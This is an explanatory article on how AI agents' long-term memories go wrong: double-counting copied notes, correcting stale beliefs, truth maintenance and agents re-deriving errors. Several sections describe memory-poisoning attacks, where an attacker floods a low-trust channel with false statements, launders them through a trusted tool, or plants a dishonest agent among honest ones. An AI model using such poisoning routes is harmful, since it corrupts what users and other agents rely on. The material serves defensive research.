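The obvious substitute, a language model's judgement, removed most of the benefit. With a model as the judge, 9.4% of stored lessons were harmful, almost as many as when the method skipped the tasks meant to expose broad lessons. Tang and colleagues also report harm by field. The rate was 1.9% for school mathematics, where a program can compare the answer with the correct one, and about 13% for memory of long conversations. (The rates by field average about 7%, twice the overall figure for the full method, so they probably count a different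 set of lessons.)

A checking program can also test the wrong thing. With the renamed calendar field, a program that relied on the service's report of success would have approved the outdated lesson. Looking up the stored event would have shown that the lesson was wrong.

Tang and colleagues leave to future work the cases where the test itself must be learned or approximated. Until that work is done, a system has to refuse entries it can't test or admit them on weaker evidence. If it refused them all, it would store how to book a return flight but not who the user's friends are.

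## Telling independent evidence from repetition

When no program can test an entry, other entries may still provide evidence for it. For example, three notes might list Linda and Mark as the friends who supported a user, while a fourth lists Linda and Joseph. A system could go with the majority, but all three matching notes may be copies of one mistake.

### The assumption behind every vote

Voting works when the reports do not share the same errors. If fifteen reports answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If all fifteen always make the same errors, the majority is no more accurate than a single report. Consistency checks on loop closures also assume that errors are not shared, so a group of false closures with the same error can defeat them.

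Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that the content of reports isn't enough to tell whether they are independent or copied. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time are both "yes". If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is 70%. If the two are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. A system that sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is off by at least seven percentage points. It can do better only if it knows something about where the reports came from.

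### One observation counted three times

An agent copies its own memories during ordinary work. Suppose it sees API X time out and stores "API X failed". At the end of the week it summarises its notes, and the summary includes the failure. Later it quotes the summary in a plan and stores the plan. Its memory now holds three entries about the failure, all from one timeout.

The noisy-OR rule, which BeliefMem uses to combine support, would treat each entry as a new observation. If the timeout has a strength of 0.7, the result is

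1 − (1 − 0.7)³ = 0.973

The agent has seen nothing new, so the belief should still be at 0.7. Raising it can change what the agent does. In the earlier example, calling API X was worthwhile if the chance of success was above one in eleven, or 9.1%. An agent that reads 0.7 as the probability of failure gives the call a 30% chance of success and tries it. If it counts a single copy of the belief as new evidence, the belief rises to 0.91, the chance of success falls to 9%, and the agent stops trying.

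Language models can make the same mistake without any formula. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models news reports about invented people and asked them whether the claims were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
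|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note every time. None of the four models is current. The models had no way to check the claims, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

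A system that looks for copies by comparing text misses the reworded copies that agents make. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but when three language models each reworded 200 articles, it linked none of them.

### How much a second report from the same source is worth

Counting each source once is correct for exact copies, but two reports from one source can each contain something the other lacks. If an agent reads a long log twice, the second reading may correct a mistake in the first, though it can't correct an error in the log itself.

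Bara gives a formula for this. If *m* reports share a fraction ρ of their error variance, they are worth

*m* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

independent reports. With ρ = 0 this is *m*, and with ρ = 1 it is 1. In between, it can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated.

Bara had a small Claude model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short memos, and combined up to 32 readings of the same memo. A method that treated the readings as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32. With 16 readings, each from a separate, independent memo, the same method's intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

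The model also tended to misread a memo in the same way each time, with a correlation of 0.72 between its reading errors. Combined with the error in the memo itself, this puts ρ at about 0.81. By the formula, 32 readings are then equivalent to only 1.2 independent reports, so an agent gains very little by rereading its own log to confirm a conclusion.

Recent models can weigh reports that depend on each other if they know how strong the dependence is. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and told them the exact error rates and dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of a report as 2.9 reports instead of one.

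An instruction to count only the first report from each source helped Haiku when the later ones were copies. When reports from the same source erred independently, the instruction made all three models do worse, because they discarded good evidence. Without exact figures for how much the reports depended on each other, Opus and Sol gave the answer that full information would support in only 32% and 44% of cases, respectively. The models weren't at fault, since they lacked the figures they needed, but an agent's memory rarely contains such figures either.

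### Memory Echo

*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) measures how copies of a claim affect an agent's memory. It defines *Memory Echo* as the extra prominence an old claim gains in searches when the system stores it again without new evidence.

Their benchmark has 190 questions and four memory systems: A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem. For each question, the researchers stored a wrong answer and gave it one of three histories. The system stored it once, stored it and retrieved it six times, or stored it, retrieved it six times and wrote a new copy after each retrieval. Every memory then received the same verified correction, followed by 30 queries that wrote nothing, and finally the model answered the question. Four measures follow the old claim:

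- *Echo density* is the share of the search results that the old claim and its copies take up, with more weight for higher ranks and closer wording.
- The *reconsolidation resistance index* runs from 0 to 1. Half of it is the part of the old claim's share that survives the correction, and half is how much space the old claim takes compared with the correction.
- *Windowed echo persistence* is the average echo density over the 30 later queries.
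- The *decision contamination effect* is how much closer the final answer is to the old claim than to the correct one, as scored by a language model.

When the only wrong entry among four results ranks first, the echo density is 1/(1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43) = 0.39, where the numbers in brackets are the weights of the four ranks. The values measured for memories without copies are almost the same as this.

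| Result | Stored once, or only read | Copied after each retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Resistance to correction, in search results | 0.45 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Persistence over 30 queries | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Final answers that adopted the old claim | 0% | 20–23% |
| Correct final answers | 98% | 64–68% |

The harm came entirely from writing the claim back to memory; retrieving it six times had no effect by itself. The correction lowered echo density from 0.93 to about 0.7, and the density then stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 through all 30 queries. This stability is expected, since those queries added nothing to memory, but it confirms that none of the four systems removes old copies unprompted.

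The researchers scripted the copying, so the benchmark can't measure how quickly copies build up in normal use. Many of the wrong answers were also absurd because they came from other questions. In one memory, "abstract art" was listed as the place a woman had moved from. A plausible falsehood might mislead the model more often.

### What the remedy for Memory Echo achieves

Li and colleagues also built a remedy, Family-Provenance-Authority. Each copy carries a label that links it to its original source. When the agent searches its memory, the system passes on at most one entry per source, holds back entries that a verified correction has replaced, and directs the model to prefer verified evidence. Finally, it checks the draft answer against that evidence. The old entries stay in storage.

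Averaged over the read-only and copied histories, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. Decision contamination fell from 0.106 to 0.030 with DeepSeek and from 0.109 to 0.038 with Kimi. Tests of the individual parts, run with DeepSeek, show which ones produced the gain.

| Version | Correct answers | Answers that adopted the old claim |
|---|---|---|
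| No remedy | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| One entry per source | 65.1% | 9.5% |
| Replaced entries held back | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| Both | 63.7% | 1.2% |
| Both, with verified evidence preferred | 91.2% | 3.1% |
| Full remedy, with the answer check | 92.0% | 2.8% |

Counting each source once made the answers much worse and hardly reduced the use of old claims. Withholding replaced entries removed most of the old claims, but accuracy rose only when the model also received the verified correction. In this benchmark the correction is the right answer, so much of the gain comes from telling the model which entry is correct.

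When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 38% to 21%, because it withheld old entries and had nothing to replace them with. It also lowered accuracy on travel planning from 79% to 69%, because the agent had not been adopting old answers there and the remedy removed useful context. On shopping and medical questions, where old answers were a problem, the remedy raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

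### Limiting trust by source

Copies do less harm if the source of an entry limits how much it can count. Singh's memory system Nous uses a simple rule:

trust = min(what the source earns, what the content suggests)

A web page's trust score can't exceed the limit set for web pages, however confident its wording. Hesitant wording can still lower the score of a good source. For example, a false statement that scores 0.96 for its wording but comes from a channel trusted at 0.2 gets a trust score of 0.2.

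Singh tested the rule on a simulated memory that held four trusted statements. An attacker added up to 50 false ones through a channel trusted at 0.2. Nous kept the true value in every trial. With 50 false statements, the attack succeeded every time against memories that kept the latest value, kept the majority value or judged trust from a statement's wording.

Bayes' rule explains why the number of false statements made no difference. With two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds of the value it states by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the trust in the statement. At a trust of 0.5 the factor is 1, so any number of statements leaves the odds unchanged. At 0.55 the factor is 1.22, and fifty statements multiply the odds by about 23,000. That is enough to outweigh four trusted statements at 0.9, which multiply the odds of their value by only 9⁴, or 6,561. Consistent with this, Singh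 found that the defence works up to a trust of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

Below 0.5, the factor is less than 1, so a statement counts as evidence against its own content. If this rule is applied literally, an attacker could discredit a true belief by repeating it through an untrusted channel. Singh doesn't report testing this. When there are only two possible values, ignoring such statements would avoid the problem.

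The rule also has a cost. When a true correction arrived through a channel trusted at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

### Why the label has to follow the entry

Suppose an agent reads a false claim on a web page and writes it into its own summary. If the system labels the summary as the agent's own work, the claim's trust rises from 0.2 to perhaps 0.9. Singh tested a version of this by sending the false statements through a trusted tool, and the attack again succeeded every time. The attack failed when the statements kept the low trust of their original source. Singh says the defence requires tracking sources in this way and that doing so is hard. Nous doesn't yet do it outside the simulation.

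*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes treating two entries that agree as independent only if the system knows the original sources of both and they share none. A summary of an email and a log is therefore not independent of a second note drawn from the same log. Bara points out that this test can still count dependent entries as independent, because two documents may depend on a third that nobody recorded.

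Showing the label to the model may not be enough. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents acted on how confidently a memory was worded, whatever its source, and ignored a label attached to it. Condensing the notes made this worse by removing words such as "reportedly". Nous applies its limit in a calculation, so it doesn't depend on the model heeding a label.

### One false statement from a trusted source

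Neither the rule nor perfect labels protect the agent from an ordinary mistake by a source that deserves its trust. If a colleague with a trust score of 0.9 gives the agent a wrong server address, and the memory has no other information about it, the agent will be 90% confident in that address. This happens even though the label is accurate, and the limit has no effect.

If four true statements from trusted sources came first, the colleague's mistake only lowers the odds in favour of the truth from 6,561:1 to 729:1. But suppose the agent copies the mistake into four more notes, and the system counts each as independent evidence with 0.9 reliability. The five false statements then outweigh the four true ones, and the odds become 9:1 in favour of the mistake. Tracking sources would stop the system from counting the copies as new evidence, but it would not prevent the first error.

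Most honest mistakes in agents' notes come from the agent's own experience. Agent 7's belief that Place could not stack blocks, for example, had the most direct source an agent can have. An agent that refused to trust such sources could believe almost nothing.

### Agents that share a memory

A second agent may not provide an independent check, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

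*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models don't remove the problem. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) show mathematically that shared errors can keep a committee's error rate above a minimum, however many voters join. Their model also predicted the losses of real committees better when it accounted for shared errors.

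Agents that read the same material are even less independent. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues put one agent that promoted a false claim among five honest ones. All six could exchange messages, keep private memories, and search and publish on a simulated web. The researchers tested ten models on 540 claims about invented things. When asked on their own, the models accepted at most 9% of the claims. After ten rounds together, the honest agents accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom.

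The five honest agents behaved much like a single agent. With GPT-5.5, each accepted 52% of the claims on average. If their judgments had been independent, all five would have accepted the same claim about 4% of the time, but they did so for 47.5% of claims. Part of this overlap arose because some claims were easier to believe than others, but accepting those claims is still an error the agents share.

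Most of the damage came through the shared web. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, agents that could only search the web accepted 85% of the claims. Agents limited to conversation accepted 27.5%, and those with only their private memory accepted 6.6%, close to the rate for a model asked on its own. Acceptance was 88% even when only one of ten search results was a false article. It also stayed high when honest agents published nothing, so their repetition of the claims was not the main cause. The simulated web initially held nothing about the invented things, so the agents had little evidence against the claims.

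If ten agents read "API X failed" in a team's shared memory and avoid API X, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original timeout. An agent that calls API X adds a new observation, even if it runs on the same model as the others.

When Yu and colleagues removed the dishonest agent halfway through, acceptance of the false claim changed by less than one percentage point in both models they tested. Adding articles that refuted the claim lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance from 84% to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 28%. A general reminder to think independently lowered it only to 80%.

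A shared memory could instead refuse to store a lesson until it has independent support. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) tried this in *When Not to Write Memory*, using 120 candidate lessons from real agent records. Their method groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that they don't count as independent evidence. Of the lessons it stored, 3% were unsafe, compared with 37% for a method that checked only the number of sources and the scope of the lesson. But it sent 69% of the candidates to a person for review. A simpler rule, which sent every candidate without independent support to review, was about as safe and sent 49%.

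Qi and colleagues also had people review 133 important candidates from outside coding agents. The reviewers found none of them safe to store without further review, including the eleven that had passed the method's automatic checks. Among those eleven were standard program output and notes that applied only to a single debugging session.

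## Keeping the evidence so that a mistake can be undone

Deleting a false entry is sometimes enough to correct the mistake. Agent 7 built taller towers after Cloos and colleagues erased its false belief about stacking, though they had to find every mention of it in two files.

Deleting a false entry doesn't correct other entries that were based on it. Suppose an agent wrongly records that API X failed, switches the nightly report to service Y, and then notes that the report takes ten minutes longer. If a user deletes the first note, the agent still uses the slower service but has no record of why. The false entry may also have overwritten a true one. If the agent replaced its earlier observations of server A with a false claim that backups go to server B, deleting that claim doesn't restore the observations.

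*Retraction* means withdrawing a belief and everything that depends on it. To do this, the system must keep the original evidence, so that it can work out what it would believe without the mistake, and a record of what each belief is based on.

### Why a filter cannot take back a measurement

Roboticists faced this choice when deciding how to store a map. In their tutorial, Grisetti and colleagues distinguish *filtering* from *smoothing*. A filter keeps an estimate of the robot's current position and the map, and updates it with each new measurement. A smoother estimates the robot's whole path from the full set of measurements. Pose-graph mapping is a form of smoothing.

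In the ten-step corridor, a Kalman filter, the best-known kind, needs only two numbers, the position and its variance. With good odometry, the false loop closure pulls the position from 10 m to 0.91 m, as it did in the least-squares map, and lowers the variance from 0.1 to 0.009. The filter then discards the measurement. Its position is now wrong by nine metres, but its standard deviation is less than ten centimetres.

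Suppose the robot drives five more steps and then learns that the loop closure was false. The filter holds only a position of 5.91 m and a variance of 0.059. Many different histories could have led to those two numbers, so the system can't work out from them alone what they would have been without the false closure. It would also need a record of the closure and the later motion. A pose graph keeps both, so the back end can delete the false closure, which is one of sixteen links, solve again and put the robot at its correct position of 15 m.

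New measurements can correct a filter's estimate, but the old error makes this harder. If the robot correctly recognises a place at 15 m, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the chi-square statistic is about 1,200, so the test rejects the sighting. Without the test, the filter's estimate would move only to 13.7 m. Filters used for real maps store many more numbers, including landmark positions, but they incorporate measurements in the same way.

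Keeping the links takes more storage as the robot drives. The Intel data has fewer than 2,000 links, so the storage it needs is modest.

An agent that rewrites a single summary after every step works much like a filter, and its errors can build up across rewrites. If it instead keeps its log and stores its conclusions separately, it is closer to a pose graph.

### Keeping the conclusion or its source

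In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested what a short note has to contain for a later correction to work. In one problem, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, for a total of $46. Kwon told the model that the pens came to $27, so the model arrived at $55 and kept using the wrong figure for up to eight more turns. A program then condensed the session into a note. A new session received only that note and a correction, which named the pens subtotal as the error without giving the right figure. The *reclaim rate* is the share of cases in which the model then gave exactly the right answer.

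The program wrote three kinds of note within the same size limit. The first kept the conclusion, that the total was $55, and dropped the prices. The second did the reverse. The third kept the conclusion and added neutral filler until it was at least as long as the second, to check whether length alone made a difference. The table gives the reclaim rates for the shortest notes, on arithmetic problems and on logic puzzles.

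| What the note kept | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Grok 4.3 | Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | Logic, Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 0% | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Conclusion and filler | 0% | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| Source | 99% | 100% | 79% | 96% |

The zeros for arithmetic were inevitable, because no model can work out the prices from the number 55. In the logic puzzles, the conclusion came with a damaged clue, and the stronger model could often reconstruct the answer from that clue.

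Without the source, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time the note was empty. When the note contained the wrong conclusion, Llama gave a wrong total in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%, so for these two models a wrong note was worse than an empty one. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both situations, but only when they were allowed to. When the answer had to go into a required number field, as it does in many calls to other software, GPT-5.4 returned the old wrong total in 72% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all of them.

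A user who knows the right answer can supply it. When given the correct total, Llama and Sonnet adopted it every time, even with the conclusion-only note. Opus adopted it in 22% of cases and otherwise declined to answer.

Keeping the conclusion beside its source does little harm if there is room for both. With both kept, the reclaim rate was 95% for Llama and 100% for Sonnet and Opus.

In Kwon's program, the source facts were already identified, while a real agent has to guess which facts those are. In a more realistic test, the rule that determined an amount of money appeared once in a conversation of about 25 turns, among names, places and small talk. Llama summarised the conversation and GPT-4o-mini answered from the summary. As the summaries got shorter, the reclaim rate fell from 46% to zero. When Llama was told to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the rate stayed between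 56% and 82%.

### One error in a chain of notes

Agents write new notes from old ones, so Kwon also tested chains of notes. At each step, the model learned of one more purchase and gave the running total. Only a note of up to 200 characters carried over from one step to the next. Kwon overstated the first purchase by $7, then sent a correction at the end and asked for the true total.

| Steps | Wrong totals, conclusion kept (Llama / Sonnet) | Repaired at the end, conclusion kept | Repaired at the end, source kept |
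|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 12% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 17% / 12% | 88% / 100% |
| 4 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 8% / 0% | 75% / 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 / 7.0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With notes that kept the conclusion, the one planted error made about seven of eight totals wrong, and the correction never repaired an eight-step chain. In a control without the planted error, neither model gave a wrong total at any length, so passing notes along did not create errors by itself. A running total is close to the worst case because every later total includes the first purchase. An error about one user's favourite restaurant would affect far fewer later notes.

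Keeping the source worked as long as the purchases fitted into 200 characters. When they didn't, the program dropped the earliest ones to make room. At four steps, the share of chains repaired was exactly the share whose purchases still fitted. At eight steps none fitted, so every repair failed.

An incomplete source can also mislead the model. In a related test with longer shopping lists, Opus added up the remaining items and gave the sum as the full total in all 96 cases. When the note stated how many of the original items it contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined in 94 cases, while Llama did so in only six. A program did better than either model by checking each note before storing it. It recomputed the answer from the note, compared it with the answer from the full list, and caught all 456 incomplete notes.

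These limits apply when the system discards the original session. Kwon points out that if the system keeps the full log, a note can hold the conclusion and a pointer to the evidence in the log. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* that a pointer can be worth storing even if it contains no information about the answer, because it makes the answer easier to find.

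### Wrong notes and wrong actions

Kwon repeated the comparison on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests and a program checks the resulting database. In twelve retail cases, a customer wanted to exchange or change one item. The source was the list of features the customer had asked for, and the conclusion was the wrong exchange the agent had settled on. After a correction, agents carried out the right action in 76% of runs with the source, 6% with the conclusion, 4% with a padded conclusion, and 3% with an empty note.

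These averages cover eight models of very different ability. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 were always right with the source and never right with the conclusion, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 26% of the time with the source and 11% with the conclusion. Some weaker models also took wrong actions with an empty note, so this test supports keeping the source but doesn't show that a wrong note is worse than no note.

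Kwon then required the agents to act on the conclusion-only note. When they could hand the customer over to a person, the four strongest models did so in at least 85% of runs. Without that option, Grok made the wrong exchange in 92% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 79%. Opus made it in 4% and usually refused to act. The option to hand over the case therefore prevented much of the harm from the missing evidence, but it could not restore the evidence.

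### Truth maintenance on four beliefs

A system with a complete log could respond to any mistake by deleting all its conclusions and deriving them again, but that wastes work and can discard good results. Lin and colleagues give an example with three projects. The first is finished, the second needs a valid audit receipt, and the third can go ahead only if the other two are in order. If the receipt becomes invalid, the agent has to revise the second and third projects, but resetting the first as well would make it repeat finished work.

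Artificial-intelligence researchers worked out how to revise selectively in the 1970s and 1980s. In Jon Doyle's *truth maintenance system* of 1979, each belief is stored with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs or observations that support it. Suppose an agent has these four beliefs:

```
A: API X is down   <---- a timeout on Monday
        |
        v
B: Send the nightly report through service Y
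        |
        v
C: The report takes ten minutes longer
        |
        v
D: Start the report by 18:00   <---- the user asked for this
```

The agent then learns that Monday's timeout came from a temporary limit on requests. Belief A loses its only justification, so the system withdraws it. B depended on A, and C depended on B, so the system withdraws them too. D loses one justification but keeps the other, the user's request, so it stays. Deleting only A would have left B and C in place, and deleting everything downstream of A would have removed D even though the user's request still supported it.

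The system labels each belief "in" or "out" and keeps its justifications, so withdrawing a belief doesn't erase anything. If API X really does break down next month, A becomes "in" again and the system can restore B and C without repeating the reasoning.

Circular justifications need special care. Suppose the agent also notes that the report has gone through service Y all week, and takes this as a sign that API X is still down. The belief that X is down and the belief that the report should go through Y now support each other. When the timeout turns out to be harmless, the system has to withdraw both beliefs, because neither has any other support. Beliefs in language-model agents can reinforce each other in the same way, but the agents' notes seldom record which belief supports which.

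Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores the assumptions behind each belief instead of a single current label. Let *t* be the assumption that the timeout meant an outage, and *u* the assumption that the user's request is genuine. A, B and C hold under {*t*}, while D holds under {*t*} or {*u*}. The system can then compare what follows with and without *t* without relabelling anything. But *n* assumptions have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so the sets of assumptions stored for each belief can take up a lot of space.

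Both systems received their justifications from a program that recorded each step of its reasoning. A language-model agent usually writes sentences instead, so a person or a program has to work out how they depend on each other.

### Following links that someone else supplied

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies truth maintenance to memories in ordinary language. The system deletes nothing and gives each memory one of four states. If an agent learns that a hotel has sold out, PACMI marks the old record about the hotel "superseded", a claim based on that record "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim "historical only". Other memories remain "active", even those about similar hotels.

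The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with six memories each. For each case, they asked one question about the present state, one about the past, and one that wrongly assumed the old state still held. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a version of A-MEM.

Most of that advantage came from a step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without this step, errors on those questions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Following the dependency links mattered much less. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 instead of 3, and a difference that large could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.057). The links had little opportunity to help in this test. The model saw up to five memories at a time, and these included the new evidence in 98.7% of cases, so it could usually detect the problem without following the links.

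The benchmark also supplied the links, so PACMI never had to find them. The results are better evidence for keeping old records. A system that rewrote its memories in place correctly answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while PACMI got all of them right.

StateGraph, the system described in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), looks for links between beliefs in an agent's history. For each possible link, it asks a language model whether the second belief would still hold without the first. It withdraws a belief only if a strict dependency fails and no independent support remains, so it would keep belief D in the example. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph identified the affected beliefs more accurately than a reimplementation of a rival system. Its lead was 6.9 percentage points when the effects were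 one step away and 26 points at three or more steps. A larger lead at greater distances is what one would expect if following links helps, but the benchmark is small.

### Recording dependencies as they arise

Some of the same researchers tried to record each dependency when the agent relies on it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a memory for agents that publish software and other digital objects. In the paper's example, a software library uses a model whose signature depends on a security key. The agent checks all three in the first session, and they pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks to publish the library. A search of the notes finds that the library passed its check but returns nothing about the key.

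The old note was true when the agent wrote it, so it is stale rather than false. But the system needs the same links to withdraw it as to withdraw a false belief.

Tether works in three steps:

1. When the agent records that an object passed a check, a language model also records the exact versions of the other objects on which that result rests.
2. Before each new request, a program follows these links through the whole memory. If anything underneath a passed check has failed or has a newer version, the program marks the check as unsettled.
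3. The agent sees the unsettled result and repeats the check before publishing.

The researchers simulated 60 long histories and made 720 requests, each with several objects to publish. The table shows how often agents published an object when something it depended on had failed.

| Memory | Faulty objects published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, everything checked | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 1.08 |
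| Mem0 | 42% | 2.01 |
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Agents with A-MEM and Graphiti were fairly safe, mainly because they repeated most checks. A cruder rule, which withdrew every earlier result after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

Tether marks results as unsettled each time it reads them and doesn't store the mark. When the researchers stored it, agents published 2% of the faulty objects, because later memory updates treated the stored marks as if someone had reported them.

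In these tests, the user stated each dependency in the same session as the check that relied on it. In a further test, the user sometimes mentioned the dependencies one session earlier or two sessions later. Tether recorded 84% of the links in the earlier case and agents published 9.4% of the faulty objects; in the later case, it recorded 66% and they published 22.1%. Missing links account for almost all of the faulty objects published. Agents published 40 of the 81 faulty objects that had at least one link missing, compared with 1 of the 370 for which Tether had recorded the full chain.

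Deleting links at random did similar damage. Agents published 5.8% of the faulty objects when 5% of the links were missing, and 21.2% when 20% were missing. The quality of the model that writes the memory also matters. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, both wrote the memory and acted as the agent, it published 30% of the faulty objects. About half of those failures involved a missing link, and in the other half the model had never recorded the original fault. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still check everything if even one mistake would be unacceptable.

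### Noticing a change and repairing it

A system may correctly withdraw a false belief but replace it with another false one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures these two steps separately. Its benchmark simulates a year of a person's emails, calendar and other records, from which an assistant derives 48 items. Most are facts, such as a contact's employer, but six depend on the person's own definitions. For example, an "important contact" might be anyone the person had a certain number of one-off meetings with in recent weeks.

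The researchers then change a record, delete one, or change a definition. They describe the share of affected items that the assistant gets right as

(1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*

where *m* is the share of changes the memory missed, *r* is the share of renewed items that came out right, and *a* is the share that were right without such a renewal. Noticing every change is therefore worth *r* − *a*.

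With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, noticing was worth nothing for items that depended on a changed definition. The model got 6.7% of them right when it derived them again, compared with 7.5% when the memory missed the change. With a program that calculated the items exactly, the figures were 100% and 62%, so noticing was worth 38 percentage points. (The 62% is high because that memory also used the program whenever new records led it to write an item afresh.)

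Stronger models repair more mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 50% of the changed definition items right with a selection of the records and 92% with all of them, close to the 97% that exact calculation achieved. But reading all the records took up to 44,000 tokens per item. Qwen3.5-9B got only 7% right even with every record, so it failed because of the calculation, not missing evidence.

After a deletion, the right response is usually to stop giving the old answer, which requires no calculation. In these cases, noticing the change helped even the small model, raising its share of correct responses from 9% to 58%.

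Xu and colleagues also tested having the system watch only the records that the model cited as evidence. The system missed 16.9% of the changed items after records changed and 32.4% after definitions changed. The citations were often sound, but they could not include records that did not exist yet. If a new meeting makes Ana an important contact, no old citation points to that meeting. Watching every source of an item avoided nearly all such misses, but it made the system renew more than 99% of the items that had not changed.

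A system that lists the evidence behind a belief can withdraw the belief if that evidence fails. To detect new evidence that would change the belief, the system also needs a list of the kinds of record relevant to that belief.

### Errors that return after deletion

Dependency links between notes can also miss errors that spread through the agent's own behaviour. A false rule influences what the agent does, the log records those actions, and the agent later uses the log to derive a new rule that repeats the mistake. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) calls this *error reproduction*.

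Agent 7's belief that Place could not stack blocks shows how this might happen. Suppose someone deletes the belief but keeps the log, which records many towers the agent built by throwing. A model used to extract lessons from this log may well produce the rule that throwing is the way to build towers. Deleting the belief also leaves any rules the agent had already derived from it, unless someone finds and deletes those too.

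Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in their own agents' memories. They flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if the agent had derived it from work influenced by a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. Errors passing from old rules to new ones could explain this, but so could difficult tasks, which lower success and may lead agents to retrieve the same rules repeatedly.

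Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the record of each task and its outcome but stores no rules. For a new task, the agent retrieves records of similar ones and uses them in one of four ways:

- It reads the records directly.
- It extracts useful actions from successful attempts.
- It draws up a plan from successful attempts.
- It lists mistakes to avoid from failed ones.

A selection program favours the method that has worked best on similar tasks, with a small penalty for an extra model call and a bonus for methods it has rarely tried. After the task, the agent discards the guidance and keeps only the new record.

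The researchers trained agents over ten rounds of 50 tasks and then tested them on new tasks from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives the share of new tasks solved.

| Model and benchmark | Anti-Persistence | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
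| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 30.6% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 52.6% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 97.3% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
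| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 53.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 54.1% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 44.5% |

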